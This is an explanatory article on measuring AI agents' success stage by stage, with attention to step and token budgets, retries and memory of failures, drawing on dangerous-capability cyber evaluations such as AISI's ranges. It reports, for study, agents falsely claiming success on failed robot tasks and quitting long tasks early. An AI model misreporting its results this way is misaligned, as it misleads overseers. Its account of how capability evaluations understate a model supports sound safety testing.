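# Retries, backtracking and budgets when an AI agent's success is measured stage by stage

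## How success rates of separate stages are multiplied, and where budgets enter

An AI agent is a language model together with software, called a scaffold or harness, that lets it act. The harness gives the model a task, then repeatedly runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together. A step is one call to the model plus any action that follows from it. The model reads and writes in tokens, short chunks of text that are often a word or part of one. A trial is one attempt at a task. Because a model's output can vary between attempts, evaluators run several trials and report the fraction that succeed.

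Some of these evaluations test agents on tasks that nobody wants them to be able to complete, such as breaking into a company's network. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and an attack chain of 32 steps. It estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the chain. A full run is one attempt at such a task from its real beginning, under one overall budget. If the agent is good enough, evaluators can simply count successful full runs. AISI reported that by May 2026 a version of the model Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts.

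Counting successful runs gives a poor estimate of an agent's success rate when success is rare. Suppose an agent succeeds in one full run out of 400. An evaluator who does a hundred full runs will see no successes about 78% of the time (0.9975 to the hundredth power). An agent with a 3% success rate, twelve times higher, would also fail all hundred runs about 5% of the time, so an evaluator who sees a hundred failures can't tell the two agents apart with much confidence. If the first agent succeeds once in the hundred runs, its estimated success rate is 1%, four times the true rate.

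A failed full run is also weak evidence about the later parts of the task, because the agent may never have reached them. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a security task in which the agent had to observe a piece of information, do other work, and then reuse the information. In one set of runs, where the message contained no useful guidance, Gemini 2.5 Flash observed the information only 65.5% of the time. Once it had, it generally went on to finish. The other runs, about a third, failed before the model had anything to reuse, so they were no evidence about whether it could remember and reuse the information.

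### The chained estimate

In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way around this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues later analysed their method in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), as did Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026).

The evaluator cuts the task into stages, each of which ends at a defined intermediate result, its milestone. For each stage the evaluator sets up a prepared state: the files, systems and message history that would exist if the agent had already completed everything before. The agent starts from there and works on that one stage. This is a stage trial. After a number of stage trials for every stage, the evaluator multiplies the success rates. For three stages, the chained estimate is

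P(full run succeeds) = P(pass 1) × P(pass 2, given 1 passed) × P(pass 3, given 1 and 2 passed)

As a piece of probability theory this is exact, provided that the agent can only complete the task by passing all the milestones in that order. The word "given" is essential. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show why with a coin. Imagine two steps that both succeed if the same coin lands heads. Each one succeeds half the time, and multiplying the two halves gives 1/4. But the agent completes both steps half the time, because whenever the first succeeds the second does too. The correct product is 1/2 × 1. (If the second step instead needs tails, the naive product is still 1/4 and the true rate is zero.)

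So the prepared state has to represent the situations in which the agent would really start a stage. An expert can write a model solution to the earlier stages, or the evaluator can copy the end state of a randomly chosen earlier trial that succeeded. The choice can change the estimate a lot. On one small programming task, Højmark and colleagues measured a full-run success rate of 1% and got a chained estimate of 0.1% from copied states. Only seven of a hundred first-stage trials had passed, and their solutions were poor, which lowered the second stage's success rate. Starting from an expert's solution raised the estimate to 4.3%, so two reasonable-looking methods gave results that differed by a factor of about 40.

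An upper bound depends on a premise that stage trials do not test, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the "transport assumption". It holds that success rates from prepared states are at least as high as those from the states a deployed agent reaches on its own.

### What the multiplication buys

If a task has two stages and the agent passes each one time in 20, the full-run success rate is 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400. Out of 100 full runs, about 95 fail at the first stage, so the evaluator learns about the second stage from only the other five. With stage trials, the evaluator can test each stage 100 times.

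Multiplying the two stage rates gives an estimate with lower variance, which measures how widely an estimate would scatter if someone repeated the whole experiment. For the fraction of successes in 100 full runs, the variance is p(1 − p)/100 with p = 1/400, or about 0.0000249. For the product of the two stage rates, it is about 0.0000026, roughly nine and a half times lower. The true value is 0.25%. The full-run estimate typically misses it by about half a percentage point, and the product by about 0.16 points.

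Højmark and colleagues prove that this goes in the same direction for any number of stages, if every stage gets as many trials as there would have been full runs. Their proof comes down to comparing two quantities. One is the sum of the inverse stage rates, minus the number of stages, plus one; the other is the product of the inverse rates. In the example that is 20 + 20 − 2 + 1 = 39 against 400. (Their variance formula leaves out a small cross term and would put the gain at 10.5 instead of about 9.5. The inequality also holds with the full formula.)

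Splitting the task into more stages reduces the variance further, but with diminishing returns. If the full-run rate stays at 1/400 and every stage is equally hard and gets 100 trials, four stages reduce the variance by a factor of 27, eight by 43 and sixteen by 53. The comparison slightly favors the chained estimate, since 200 stage trials may cost more than 100 full runs that mostly end early. But even at double the cost, the two-stage version would still have nearly five times less variance for the same money.

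Multiplying can also produce a strong-sounding claim from trials that all failed. Phuong's team ran ten trials from each prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues recount that two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten at every stage of a four-stage task called "Implement paper", and that the reported upper bound on the chance of one complete trial succeeding was below 1 in 2,700. Forty failed runs of the full task would have supported a bound of only about 9%. The difference comes entirely from multiplying the stages, so the lower bound is only as reliable as the assumptions that justify multiplying.

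Low variance is no protection here. It means that repeated experiments would agree with one another, and they can agree on a wrong number. (In a ten-task comparison with full runs, Højmark and colleagues did find that chained estimates often came out too low.)

### Where a limit slips in

A stage trial succeeds when the agent reaches the milestone, but it is harder to say when a trial has failed, because an agent that has not reached the milestone after 50 steps might reach it after 80. Someone has to decide when to stop. An evaluator can set a maximum number of actions or, as Phuong's team did, have a person watch and end the run. Højmark and colleagues limited a full run to 30 messages, with at most 1,024 tokens in each model response, and counted a stage trial that ran out of messages as a failure.

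The evaluator therefore measures the chance that the agent reaches the milestone within the stage limit, b. Changing b changes the same agent's success rate on that stage. Every factor in the formula depends on such a limit, which is easy to forget because b doesn't appear in the formula.

A full run can still succeed after one of its steps fails. In their analysis of step-by-step success, Lin and colleagues multiply the steps' success rates on the assumption that a failed step cannot be repaired later. They note that agents which retry a failed tool call, or re-plan after a wrong step, do not satisfy this assumption.

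Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations, can cap clock time, working time (clock time minus time spent waiting, such as for a model connection), messages, turns, tokens and money. A turn, or step, is one call to the model. According to AISI's *Setting Limits*, trials that hit a cap are still scored, "nearly always" as incorrect.

Limits on messages, turns and tokens behave differently when a trial starts from a prepared state that includes a message history. Inspect's message limit counts the copied history, so with a limit of 30 and a history of 22, the agent has 8 messages left for the stage. A turn limit doesn't count the history. A limit on total tokens counts it at every call, because the model reads it each time, so the same limit allows fewer steps in a late stage than in an early one. Inspect can avoid this by counting only the tokens that the model writes. Two evaluators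 could therefore both report "the same limit for every stage" but allow quite different amounts of work in the later stages.

The word "budget" is also ambiguous. The agent's budget is what the agent may use in one attempt, written B for a full run and b for a stage trial. The evaluator's budget is what the tester can use across all the trials. In the experiments just described, the 30 messages belonged to the agent's budget and the hundred trials per stage to the evaluator's. Højmark and colleagues mean the evaluator's budget when they write of estimating a success rate "with a limited token budget", while Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues mean the agent's when they ask what an agent could do within a budget of B attempts. A larger evaluator's budget allows more trials, which reduces the random error in the measurement, whereas a larger agent's budget changes what is being measured.

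Giving each stage its own step budget can make the chained estimate far too low. Suppose an agent has to set up a server and then write a working program on it, with a limit of 100 steps for the full run. The server takes about 10 steps and the program about 70, so the agent nearly always finishes. An evaluator then tests the two stages separately and allows 50 steps for each. The agent passes every server trial but fails every programming trial, because the evaluator stops it about 20 steps before it would finish. Multiplying the two success rates gives an estimate of zero.

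The chained estimate can also be too high. Suppose the server and the bug each take 70 steps, and the evaluator allows 100 steps for each stage. The agent then passes both kinds of stage trial and the chained estimate is close to one, but no full run finishes by step 100. Retries and backtracking can also make the estimate wrong. In a full run, the agent can try a different approach to the bug, or go back and rebuild a server that it set up badly. How much extra work this takes depends on how much finished work a failure destroys. A stage trial that starts with an expert's flawless server never requires this rebuilding.

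### Why a low estimate is the dangerous one

Developers use such estimates in inability arguments. According to *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), an argument of this kind tries to show that a model lacks the skill to do something dangerous, so that it would fail even if it wanted to succeed and nothing else stood in its way. AISI has published a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks, which concludes that a system isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable level of risk. An estimate that is too high can undermine a true inability argument and lead to unnecessary safeguards or delays. If the estimate is too low, a false argument can look sound, and the developer may release a model that can perform the dangerous action.

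Evaluations already tend to underestimate what a model can do, because the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst it is capable of, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Tight budgets can add to the underestimate. If a benchmark is meant to measure an agent's general capacity for cyberattacks, a token budget that stops the agent too early undermines the result, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), and AISI has found that recent models do substantially better on cyber tasks with larger budgets. The EU's AI Code of Practice, as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires its signatories to minimise "under-elicitation", meaning tests that fail to draw out what a model can do, and to match the capabilities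 of potential misuse actors. One example it gives of how to do this is adapting the amount of computation the model may use during the test.

Small errors in the stage success rates compound when the rates are multiplied. If slightly tight limits lower each stage's success rate by a tenth of its value, a four-stage estimate comes out about a third too low. For a 32-link chain like "The Last Ones", the estimate would be about 1/29 of the true value. Running more trials under the same limits would shrink the error bars but wouldn't correct the estimate.

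## Which full-run budget the estimate should describe

A chained estimate predicts how often a full run succeeds, but an agent's success rate changes with its budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the chained estimate for that model were 12%, it would be more than twice the true rate for the smaller budget and less than half the true rate for the larger one. Nobody can say whether 12% is too high or too low until the evaluator names the full-run budget B.

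B also needs a more specific unit than "tokens", because papers count cached tokens differently. Most of what a model re-reads at each call comes from a cache, which costs much less than reading new text. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave each agent ten hours and 5 million tokens, counting each output token as two new input tokens and each cached token as a tenth of one. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave each agent 100 million tokens and counted cached tokens in full. A call that re-reads 100,000 cached tokens, reads 1,000 new ones and writes 1,000 would use 102,000 tokens under full counting and 13,000 under the weighted rule. If every call looked like that, 100 million tokens would allow about 980 calls and 5 million would allow about 385, so the larger budget would be about 2.5 times the smaller one, not 20 times.

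An evaluator can choose B in at least three ways. They can find the point where a larger budget stops helping, match the resources of the person or group who might misuse the agent, or start from the budget a known solution needs and add some slack.

### Where more budget stops helping

If an agent's success rate has levelled off, the evaluator can pick any budget B on the flat part of the curve with little effect on the estimate. It was once reasonable to hope for such a plateau, because older agents lost track of what they had done and recovered badly from failures, so a larger budget mostly raised the cost and added few successes.

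AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, checked whether that still held for models released up to November 2025. Each ran a selection of its own private cyber tasks, AISI with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular with a limit of 1,000 turns. Both used software that condenses older parts of the conversation so that an agent could keep working after filling the model's context window. Success rates kept rising with the budget, and newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones. In AISI's tests, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. For example, going from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million would be a bit over five points per doubling. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to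 50 million tokens. AISI cautions that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, and that the result may not carry over to other kinds of task.

AISI uses a much lower cap when it compares models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that it completes 80% of the time. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task for these measurements. The low cap keeps results comparable over the years, and without it the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5, for instance, succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks under the cap, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

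AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to attack in many steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model's first test on "The Last Ones", a 32-step range. The model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, completed 22 steps on average, and was still gaining from extra tokens at the limit. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on two ranges and reports gains of up to 59% between 10 and 100 million tokens, with no plateau.

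A cap of 2.5 million tokens is fine for ranking models but would be a poor choice of B for an inability argument. In AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, the best models' estimated time horizon rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget rises from 2.5 to 50 million tokens. No model that AISI tested could complete the cyber range "The Last Ones" with less than 30 million. A chained estimate of zero for that range at B = 2.5 million would therefore be correct, but a developer could learn almost nothing from it about an attacker who lets the agent run longer. Budgets borrowed from short tasks are especially risky. Across AISI's cyber tasks and a set of software tasks, tasks that take a human ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens, comparing the successful runs that used the fewest, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

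AISI's newest result, from 1 December 2026, is on a harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If someone wanted a chained estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of B would matter a lot.

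Outside cybersecurity the picture is mixed. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than published evaluations usually allow. The average gains over the usual budgets, in points, were:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (upper end) | Tested budget | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
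| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gain on TerminalBench doesn't show a plateau, because the budget grew by only about a third. Converted to a tenfold increase, it is more than nine points. McFadyen and colleagues use a rule that corrects for this:

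g = (success at the limit − success at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

This is the recent slope in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything under 1 counts as weak remaining growth. By that rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models in AISI's set of short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million. On "The Last Ones", three of five models were still improving at 100 million. Of the other two, Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached the limit of its abilities, and a newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off after completing most of the steps.

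The rule is convenient, but it needs a lot of runs. A slope under 1 means a gain of less than 0.3 points over the last doubling. With fewer than about 330 pass/fail runs, a single late success breaks the rule, so in practice the rule becomes "no run succeeded in the second half of its budget". With ten runs that's weak evidence, because even if a quarter of all runs would succeed in the second half, ten runs would still show no late success about 6% of the time.

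A flat curve can also come from the test's other rules, such as a cap on turns, or from the agent's habits. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents tasked with improving other models. On easy mathematics problems, they made about 90% of their gains in the first half of their token use, and the last 11 million or so tokens added 2.1 points. On harder problems, they used the extra tokens to refine the strategy they had started with. Restarting might help such an agent when a longer run does not.

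Feedback also changes the curve. Repeated submissions added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam when McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they didn't. In its cyber tests, AISI also told the agent when it had solved the task. A real attacker can often tell whether a break-in worked, but on tasks whose results are hard to check, an agent would succeed less often with the same B.

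### What an attacker can afford

If the curve is still rising at the largest budget anyone has tested, B has to be set using something other than the test results. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes basing the limit on how much money the relevant attackers have. This seems right for inability arguments, and it allows for more than one B, such as a small one for a lone amateur and a large one for a state.

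Full runs often cost little. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns cost an average of less than $1 to about $20 on most challenges, and nearly $100 on a few hard ones. Prices also fall, so an estimate for "an attacker with $500" can go out of date even if the model stays the same. Irregular therefore suggests reporting tokens as well as dollars.

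An evaluator who is unsure which budget to use can set a high limit and read off the success rate at every lower one. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) does this for security agents, using cost as the main limit. Its agents didn't know their cost or token budget, which makes the results easier to interpret. An agent that can see its remaining allowance might work differently under a small budget, so the first $5 of a $50 run might not predict the results of a run limited to $5.

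Someone who can pay for one full run can often pay for a hundred. Irregular therefore reports the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of successful runs. It gives two examples, both from a state-of-the-art model.

In a challenge about a misused cryptographic scheme, the model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, so the expected cost per success was $224. Many people could afford that, even though a 1.7% success rate sounds like inability. In a challenge that involved moving through a network and exploiting a recently published vulnerability, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at an average of $40.18 per run, for an expected cost of $965 per success.

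The expected cost of $224 is an average, so spending that much doesn't guarantee a success. It buys about 59 runs at $3.81 each, and if the runs are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. With $1,000, the attacker could do 262 runs, which raises that chance to almost 99%. A chained estimate of 1.7% could be exactly right for one full run and still badly understate what this attacker can do. The evaluator therefore has to state both how much a single run may spend and how many runs the attacker may try.

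The measure also depends on the limit per run. Irregular stopped the cryptography runs after 100 iterations and the network runs after 1,000. Successful network runs cost $7.15 on average, while the failed ones must have cost about $42 each, since they ran to the limit. If every successful run had succeeded within its first $10, a $10 limit would have cut the expected cost from $965 to about $240.

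As the spending limit increases, the expected cost per success first falls and then rises. Suppose an evaluator does 100 runs. One succeeds after spending $2, and nine more succeed before reaching $5, which brings the average cost of the ten successes to $4. Two more succeed at an average of $12, and the other 88 never succeed.

| Limit per run | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
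| $2 | 1 | $200 | $200 |
| $5 | 10 | $490 | $49 |
| $20 | 12 | $1,824 | $152 |

With a $2 limit, nearly every run stops before it can succeed, so the evaluator pays for a hundred runs and gets one success. Raising the limit to $5 adds nine successes for $290, or about $32 each, which lowers the average cost per success. Raising it to $20 adds two more for $1,334, and most of that money goes to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or faces something it can't solve. In general, the curve falls as long as the additional successes cost less than the average so far, and rises once they cost more. AISI and Irregular found this shape in their own tests on difficult challenges.

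AISI suggests choosing the budget at the low point of the curve. That makes sense for an attacker who wants the cheapest success among many targets, but it can miss abilities that only show up in long runs. If the two late successes in the example came from a task that no run solves within $5, repeating $5 runs would never solve it. To argue that an agent can't do that task, the evaluator needs the longer limit, even though it costs more per success.

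Expected cost is misleading when a failure has consequences, because it assumes that the attacker can keep trying. Irregular points out that a failed attempt against a well-guarded target may alert the defenders, lead them to strengthen the system, or close that route for good. An attacker who gets one try at the cryptography challenge has a 1.7% chance of success, however much money is left. In such cases, the relevant measure is the success rate over very few attempts. Large token budgets within a single run can mislead in the same way. The range on which AISI first tested Mythos Preview had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. On a monitored network, the agent's mistakes might get it caught long before it used up its tokens.

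If no run succeeds, the expected cost is undefined. Irregular advises reporting how much the evaluator spent before giving up, since a task still unsolved after $10,000 of attempts is very different from one unsolved after $2.

### A known solution plus some slack

If an evaluator has no particular attacker in mind and no success curve that levels off, but knows one way to complete the task, the budget that solution uses can serve as a minimum. This minimum grows with the task's length. The agent will need more than this to explore and correct mistakes.

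Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SkillHorizon*, set budgets this way for 1,050 simulated business tasks in areas such as finance, logistics and manufacturing. A rule-based program first completed each task, which showed that the task was possible and how many tool calls the program needed. The agent's allowance was the program's total number of calls plus half the number that carried out business work, rounded up. If the program made 300 calls and 200 of them were business work, the agent could make 400. Every query, operation and correction counted against the allowance, even if the system rejected the call.

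The researchers sorted the tasks into five groups by the amount of text in the program's calls and their results, from up to about 64,000 tokens to about a million. Five models attempted every task. Average success fell from about 76% on the shortest tasks to 22% on the longest.

Liu and colleagues measured how much the calls beyond R helped by scoring the recorded runs as they stood after R calls and at later points up to the full allowance. They included only the 3,374 runs (of 5,250) in which something had visibly failed a business check within the first R calls. On the shortest tasks, 13.6% of these runs had succeeded after R calls and 70.8% by the end of the allowance. On the longest, the figures were 5.3% and 27.4%. In both groups, a limit of R calls, the number the program itself uses, would have hidden about four fifths of the eventual successes.

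These percentages don't apply to all runs, because the selection keeps only runs that had something to repair. Nobody tested a smaller allowance, either. The agents knew their full allowance from the start, and some might have hurried if it had been only R.

An allowance of half of A was probably enough for most runs. Successful runs typically used 8 to 12% more calls than the program did, depending on the model, and only 169 of the 2,826 failed runs ended because the allowance ran out. The first figure is slightly too low, since a run that needed more than the allowance couldn't succeed and be counted. But these tasks came with written procedures and ready-made scripts. An agent that has to work out how to get into a network may try a dozen routes that an expert's solution leaves out, so an allowance of half the expert's working steps could be far too small.

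Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, based their limit on agents' behaviour instead. They chose 80 steps for a set of software repairs. Within that limit, 98.5% of runs finished when nothing was broken or when retrying could overcome the fault. This approach avoids guessing how an agent's path differs from an expert's, but it requires agents that already finish the task. Such agents are rare for the full runs that chained estimates are meant to predict.

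### A permitted budget is not a spent one

Most failed runs in *SkillHorizon* ended because the agent submitted a final answer, which it could do at any time but had to confirm. On the longest tasks, the researchers had data on both progress and remaining budget for 706 failed final answers. In 381 of these (54.0%), the agent had completed less than a quarter of the goals and still had more than half its budget. On the shortest tasks, the share was 2.4%.

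In one of the longest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had to process 81 pages. It finished 11, using 172 of its 1,715 permitted calls, then submitted a final answer and confirmed it when asked. In its failed answers on the longest tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash typically left even more of its allowance unused, at 96%.

Early stopping also limited recovery. Liu and colleagues followed each goal that had failed a check and counted how often it passed a later one. On the shortest tasks, 84.4% of failed goals passed within three further checks and 87.9% within seven. On the longest tasks, the figures were 69.6% and 73.0%. Only 2.3% of failed goals on the longest tasks failed all seven further checks. Another 24.7% never passed but had fewer than seven checks, mostly because the agent moved on or ended the run. The small gain from four more checks, about 3.5 points in either group, may therefore not mean that the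 agents had run out of ideas.

This error biases chained estimates in the opposite direction from a tight limit. Stage trials are short tasks, on which agents seldom gave up early. If an agent reliably completes each of ten stages on its own but tends to abandon the full job after the third, every stage trial will pass and the chained estimate will be far above the success rate of full runs.

Whether that makes the estimate wrong depends on what the attacker would do. Anyone who sees that the agent has stopped with 90% of its budget left can tell it to continue, which takes no skill. *When Agents Slow Down* resumed any agent that stopped early from where it had left off, until it had used its 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues likewise invited models to refine their answer or try a different approach after each submission, and ended a run early only when a model kept repeating itself.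 An evaluator who chooses B to represent a determined attacker should keep agents going in the same way during full runs, or else describe B as a ceiling the agent may not reach.

The software around the model also matters. Liu and colleagues reran GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 of the finance tasks in a different harness, OpenAI's Codex, with the same allowances. Its success rate rose from 18% to 84%, and failed final answers fell from 38 to 8. The switch changed both the tool interface and the handling of old conversation, so the cause is unclear. A full-run budget measured in one harness is weak evidence of what the same number of calls would achieve in another.

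An agent that uses its whole budget isn't necessarily doing useful work either. Chen and colleagues also gave agents repairs they could not complete without outside help, for example because the files were read-only. In nearly all runs, the agent found enough evidence of this, usually within about the first ten steps, yet in about a third it continued until it had used all 80. When the researchers added a tool for asking a human for help, the share of runs that used all 80 steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%.

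## When a retry helps, and how it differs from a first try

An agent that fails at a stage with budget left over can try again. How much this raises its chance of success depends on what it remembers of the failure and on what the failure left behind. Suppose an agent is installing a program on a server and the installation fails. People use the word "retry" for at least four things that could happen next:

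- The agent reads the error message, fixes its command and carries on. This is a repair within the same try.
- Someone resets the server and the agent starts the installation again, with the failed try still in its message history. This is a retry with memory.
- Someone resets the server and a fresh copy of the agent starts, knowing nothing about the failure. This is a restart.
- The agent tries again on the server as the failed installation left it, perhaps with half the files in place or an account locked. This is a retry in a changed world.

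The rules of a stage trial determine whether a repair, a retry in a changed environment or a restart can count towards a success. If the evaluator ends the trial at the first error, none of them can. If the agent may work until it reaches the stage limit, it can make repairs and retry, but a restart usually needs a person or a program to reset the machine and clear the agent's memory.

### Two formulas for repeated tries

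If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that passes a stage in 30% of single tries would pass it 65.7% of the time if it had three tries. For a task with four such stages, the product of the stage rates rises from 0.8% to 18.6%. An evaluator who allows only one try per stage would underestimate that product by a factor of about 23 for an agent that can make three.

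Later tries often have a different success rate from the first. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, gives a formula with two rates, p0 for the first try and p1 for every later one:

1 − (1 − p0)(1 − p1)ⁿ⁻¹

If p0 is 30%, three tries give 43.3% when p1 is 10% and 82.5% when p1 is 50%.

The success rate on later tries can be lower even if every retry is a fresh start. Suppose an evaluator copies prepared states from earlier trials. In half of them the stage is easy and the agent succeeds 90% of the time, and in the other half it succeeds 10% of the time. The average is 50%, so the one-rate formula gives 87.5% for three tries. But after a failure, the agent is probably in one of the hard states, so its chance of success falls to 18% on the second try and 11% on the third. The true rate for three tries is 63.5%, even though the agent's chance in any given state stays the same. The evaluator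 can avoid this error by applying the formula to each prepared state separately and averaging the results.

### Errors that agents repair as they go

*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents deal with their own failures when they control a simulated robot arm. Each of the 40 tasks contains a hidden trap that defeats the obvious approach. In one, a key turns in only one direction. In another, a nearly invisible lid covers a box, so a cube dropped over the box lands on the lid. The researchers distinguish traps from slips, such as a missed grasp, which an agent can fix by repeating the action. The one-rate formula is reasonable for slips, but an agent that repeats the same approach to a trap will fail however many tries it has.

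Each task had three versions, which made 120 cases, and the agent could attempt each case up to three times. An attempt ended only when the agent said it was finished or ran out of its allowance for that attempt. Until then, nobody told the agent whether it had made a mistake. A program with full access to the simulation recorded every error and repair.

| Share of the 120 cases | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
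|---|---|---|
| Succeeded on the first attempt without an error | 6.7% | 15.0% |
| Succeeded on the first attempt after repairing an error | 43.3% | 32.5% |
| All first-attempt successes | 50.0% | 47.5% |
| Succeeded within three attempts | 86.7% | 82.5% |

About 87% of GPT-6 Astra's first-attempt successes and 68% of Claude Opus 5.5's contained an error that the agent had repaired. If attempts had ended at the first error, the success rates would have been 6.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 15.0% for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 would have looked more than twice as good, although the two models' actual success rates were about equal. GPT-6 Astra kept hold of the object on only 40% of its first grasps, against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, but it fixed its errors twice as often.

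These differences become enormous in a product. If a task had four stages, each as hard for GPT-6 Astra as the average robot task, a chained estimate would be about 1 in 50,000 from trials that ended at the first error and 1 in 16 from full first attempts. With three attempts per stage it would be 56%, though three attempts can also use three times the budget. Xie's team built the tasks to cause errors, so on ordinary work the gap between error-free and repaired success should be smaller. (Repairs were also common in the business tasks of *SkillHorizon*, where most goals that failed a check later passed one.)

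An agent can only repair an error it recognises. On the task with the invisible lid and another with a box that is too short, agents claimed success in 85% of their failed attempts. In 69% of the false claims by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the agent had noticed something odd and explained it away. The evaluator told the agent after each attempt whether it had succeeded, so even an agent that was sure it had finished would try again after a failure. In a full run, such an agent would go on to the next stage unless something in the environment revealed the failure. Stage trials in which agents are told about failures and allowed to retry can therefore overestimate success in a full run.

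### Whether it helps to remember a failure

In 34 of the robot tasks, the scene returned to its starting state after a failed attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 failed the first attempt in 57 of the 102 cases from these tasks. Xie and colleagues then ran the retries with different amounts of information about the earlier attempts.

| What the agent had from earlier attempts | Cases solved by the second attempt | Cases solved by the third attempt |
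|---|---|---|
| Everything | 24 of 57 | 36 of 57 |
| Robot readings, images and results | 20 of 57 | 29 of 57 |
| Images and results | 13 of 57 | 22 of 57 |
| Nothing | 11 of 57 | 14 of 57 |

With its full memory, the agent succeeded on 42% of second attempts and 36% of third attempts, not far below its first-attempt rate of 44%. Without memory, the rates fell to 19% and 7%. This drop follows the same pattern as the example with easy and hard prepared states, because the cases left after a failure are mostly those in which a fresh agent fails the same way again. The one-rate formula predicts 83% success within three attempts. The agent reached 79% with memory and 58% without it, while GPT-6 Astra reached 86% and 62%.

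Even with full memory, agents often repeated the choice that had caused the failure. In one task, a card has a hidden weight at one end and tips off a shelf if that end comes out first. After failing this way, the two best models slid the weighted end out first again in 10 of 11 retries. Fresh agents that were told about the weight succeeded in all nine runs. In a similar test on eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 recovered from 43% of its failures when it was told only that the attempt had failed, and from 93% when it was also told the cause.

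#### The claim that remembered failures do harm

Yang argues that memory usually makes retries worse. A failed try stays in the model's context (the text it reads at each call), and its wrong outputs make later steps more error-prone. In Yang's model, p1 is always lower than p0.

The main evidence comes from the *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* by Verdent, a company that makes a coding agent. The agent resolved 76.1% of a set of real software issues in one attempt and 81.2% within three. If each attempt had an independent 76.1% chance of success, the agent would have resolved 98.6% within three, 17.4 percentage points more than it did. Yang matches the observed result by setting p1, the chance that a retry succeeds after a failure, to 11.3%.

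This is weak evidence for contamination. The formula has one free parameter, and Yang chose its value to match one number, so it was bound to fit. A mixture of easy and hard issues would produce the same gap. Verdent also defines the three-attempt figure as the share of issues resolved "within up to three attempts", which could describe attempts with or without memory of earlier ones. Yang assumes they were consecutive attempts in the same context.

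The paper also reports data on two other coding agents, USEagent and OpenHands, which made five independent attempts at each issue with no memory of earlier failures. The one-rate formula was too high by 37.2 points for USEagent and 34.9 for OpenHands. Fitting the two-rate formula to these agents gives a p1 of about 7% for both, far below their first-attempt rates of 33.2% and 26.8%. Since earlier failures could not have contaminated these attempts, a drop of this kind does not establish contamination. Yang attributes the gaps for these two agents to differences in difficulty between issues and treats that as a separate problem, but the same differences could explain Verdent's gap.

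Yang also concludes that clearing the context before a retry always helps. This conclusion follows directly from the model's assumption that p1 is below p0. In the robot tests, however, clearing the memory made retries much less successful.

#### When notes about failures helped and when they didn't

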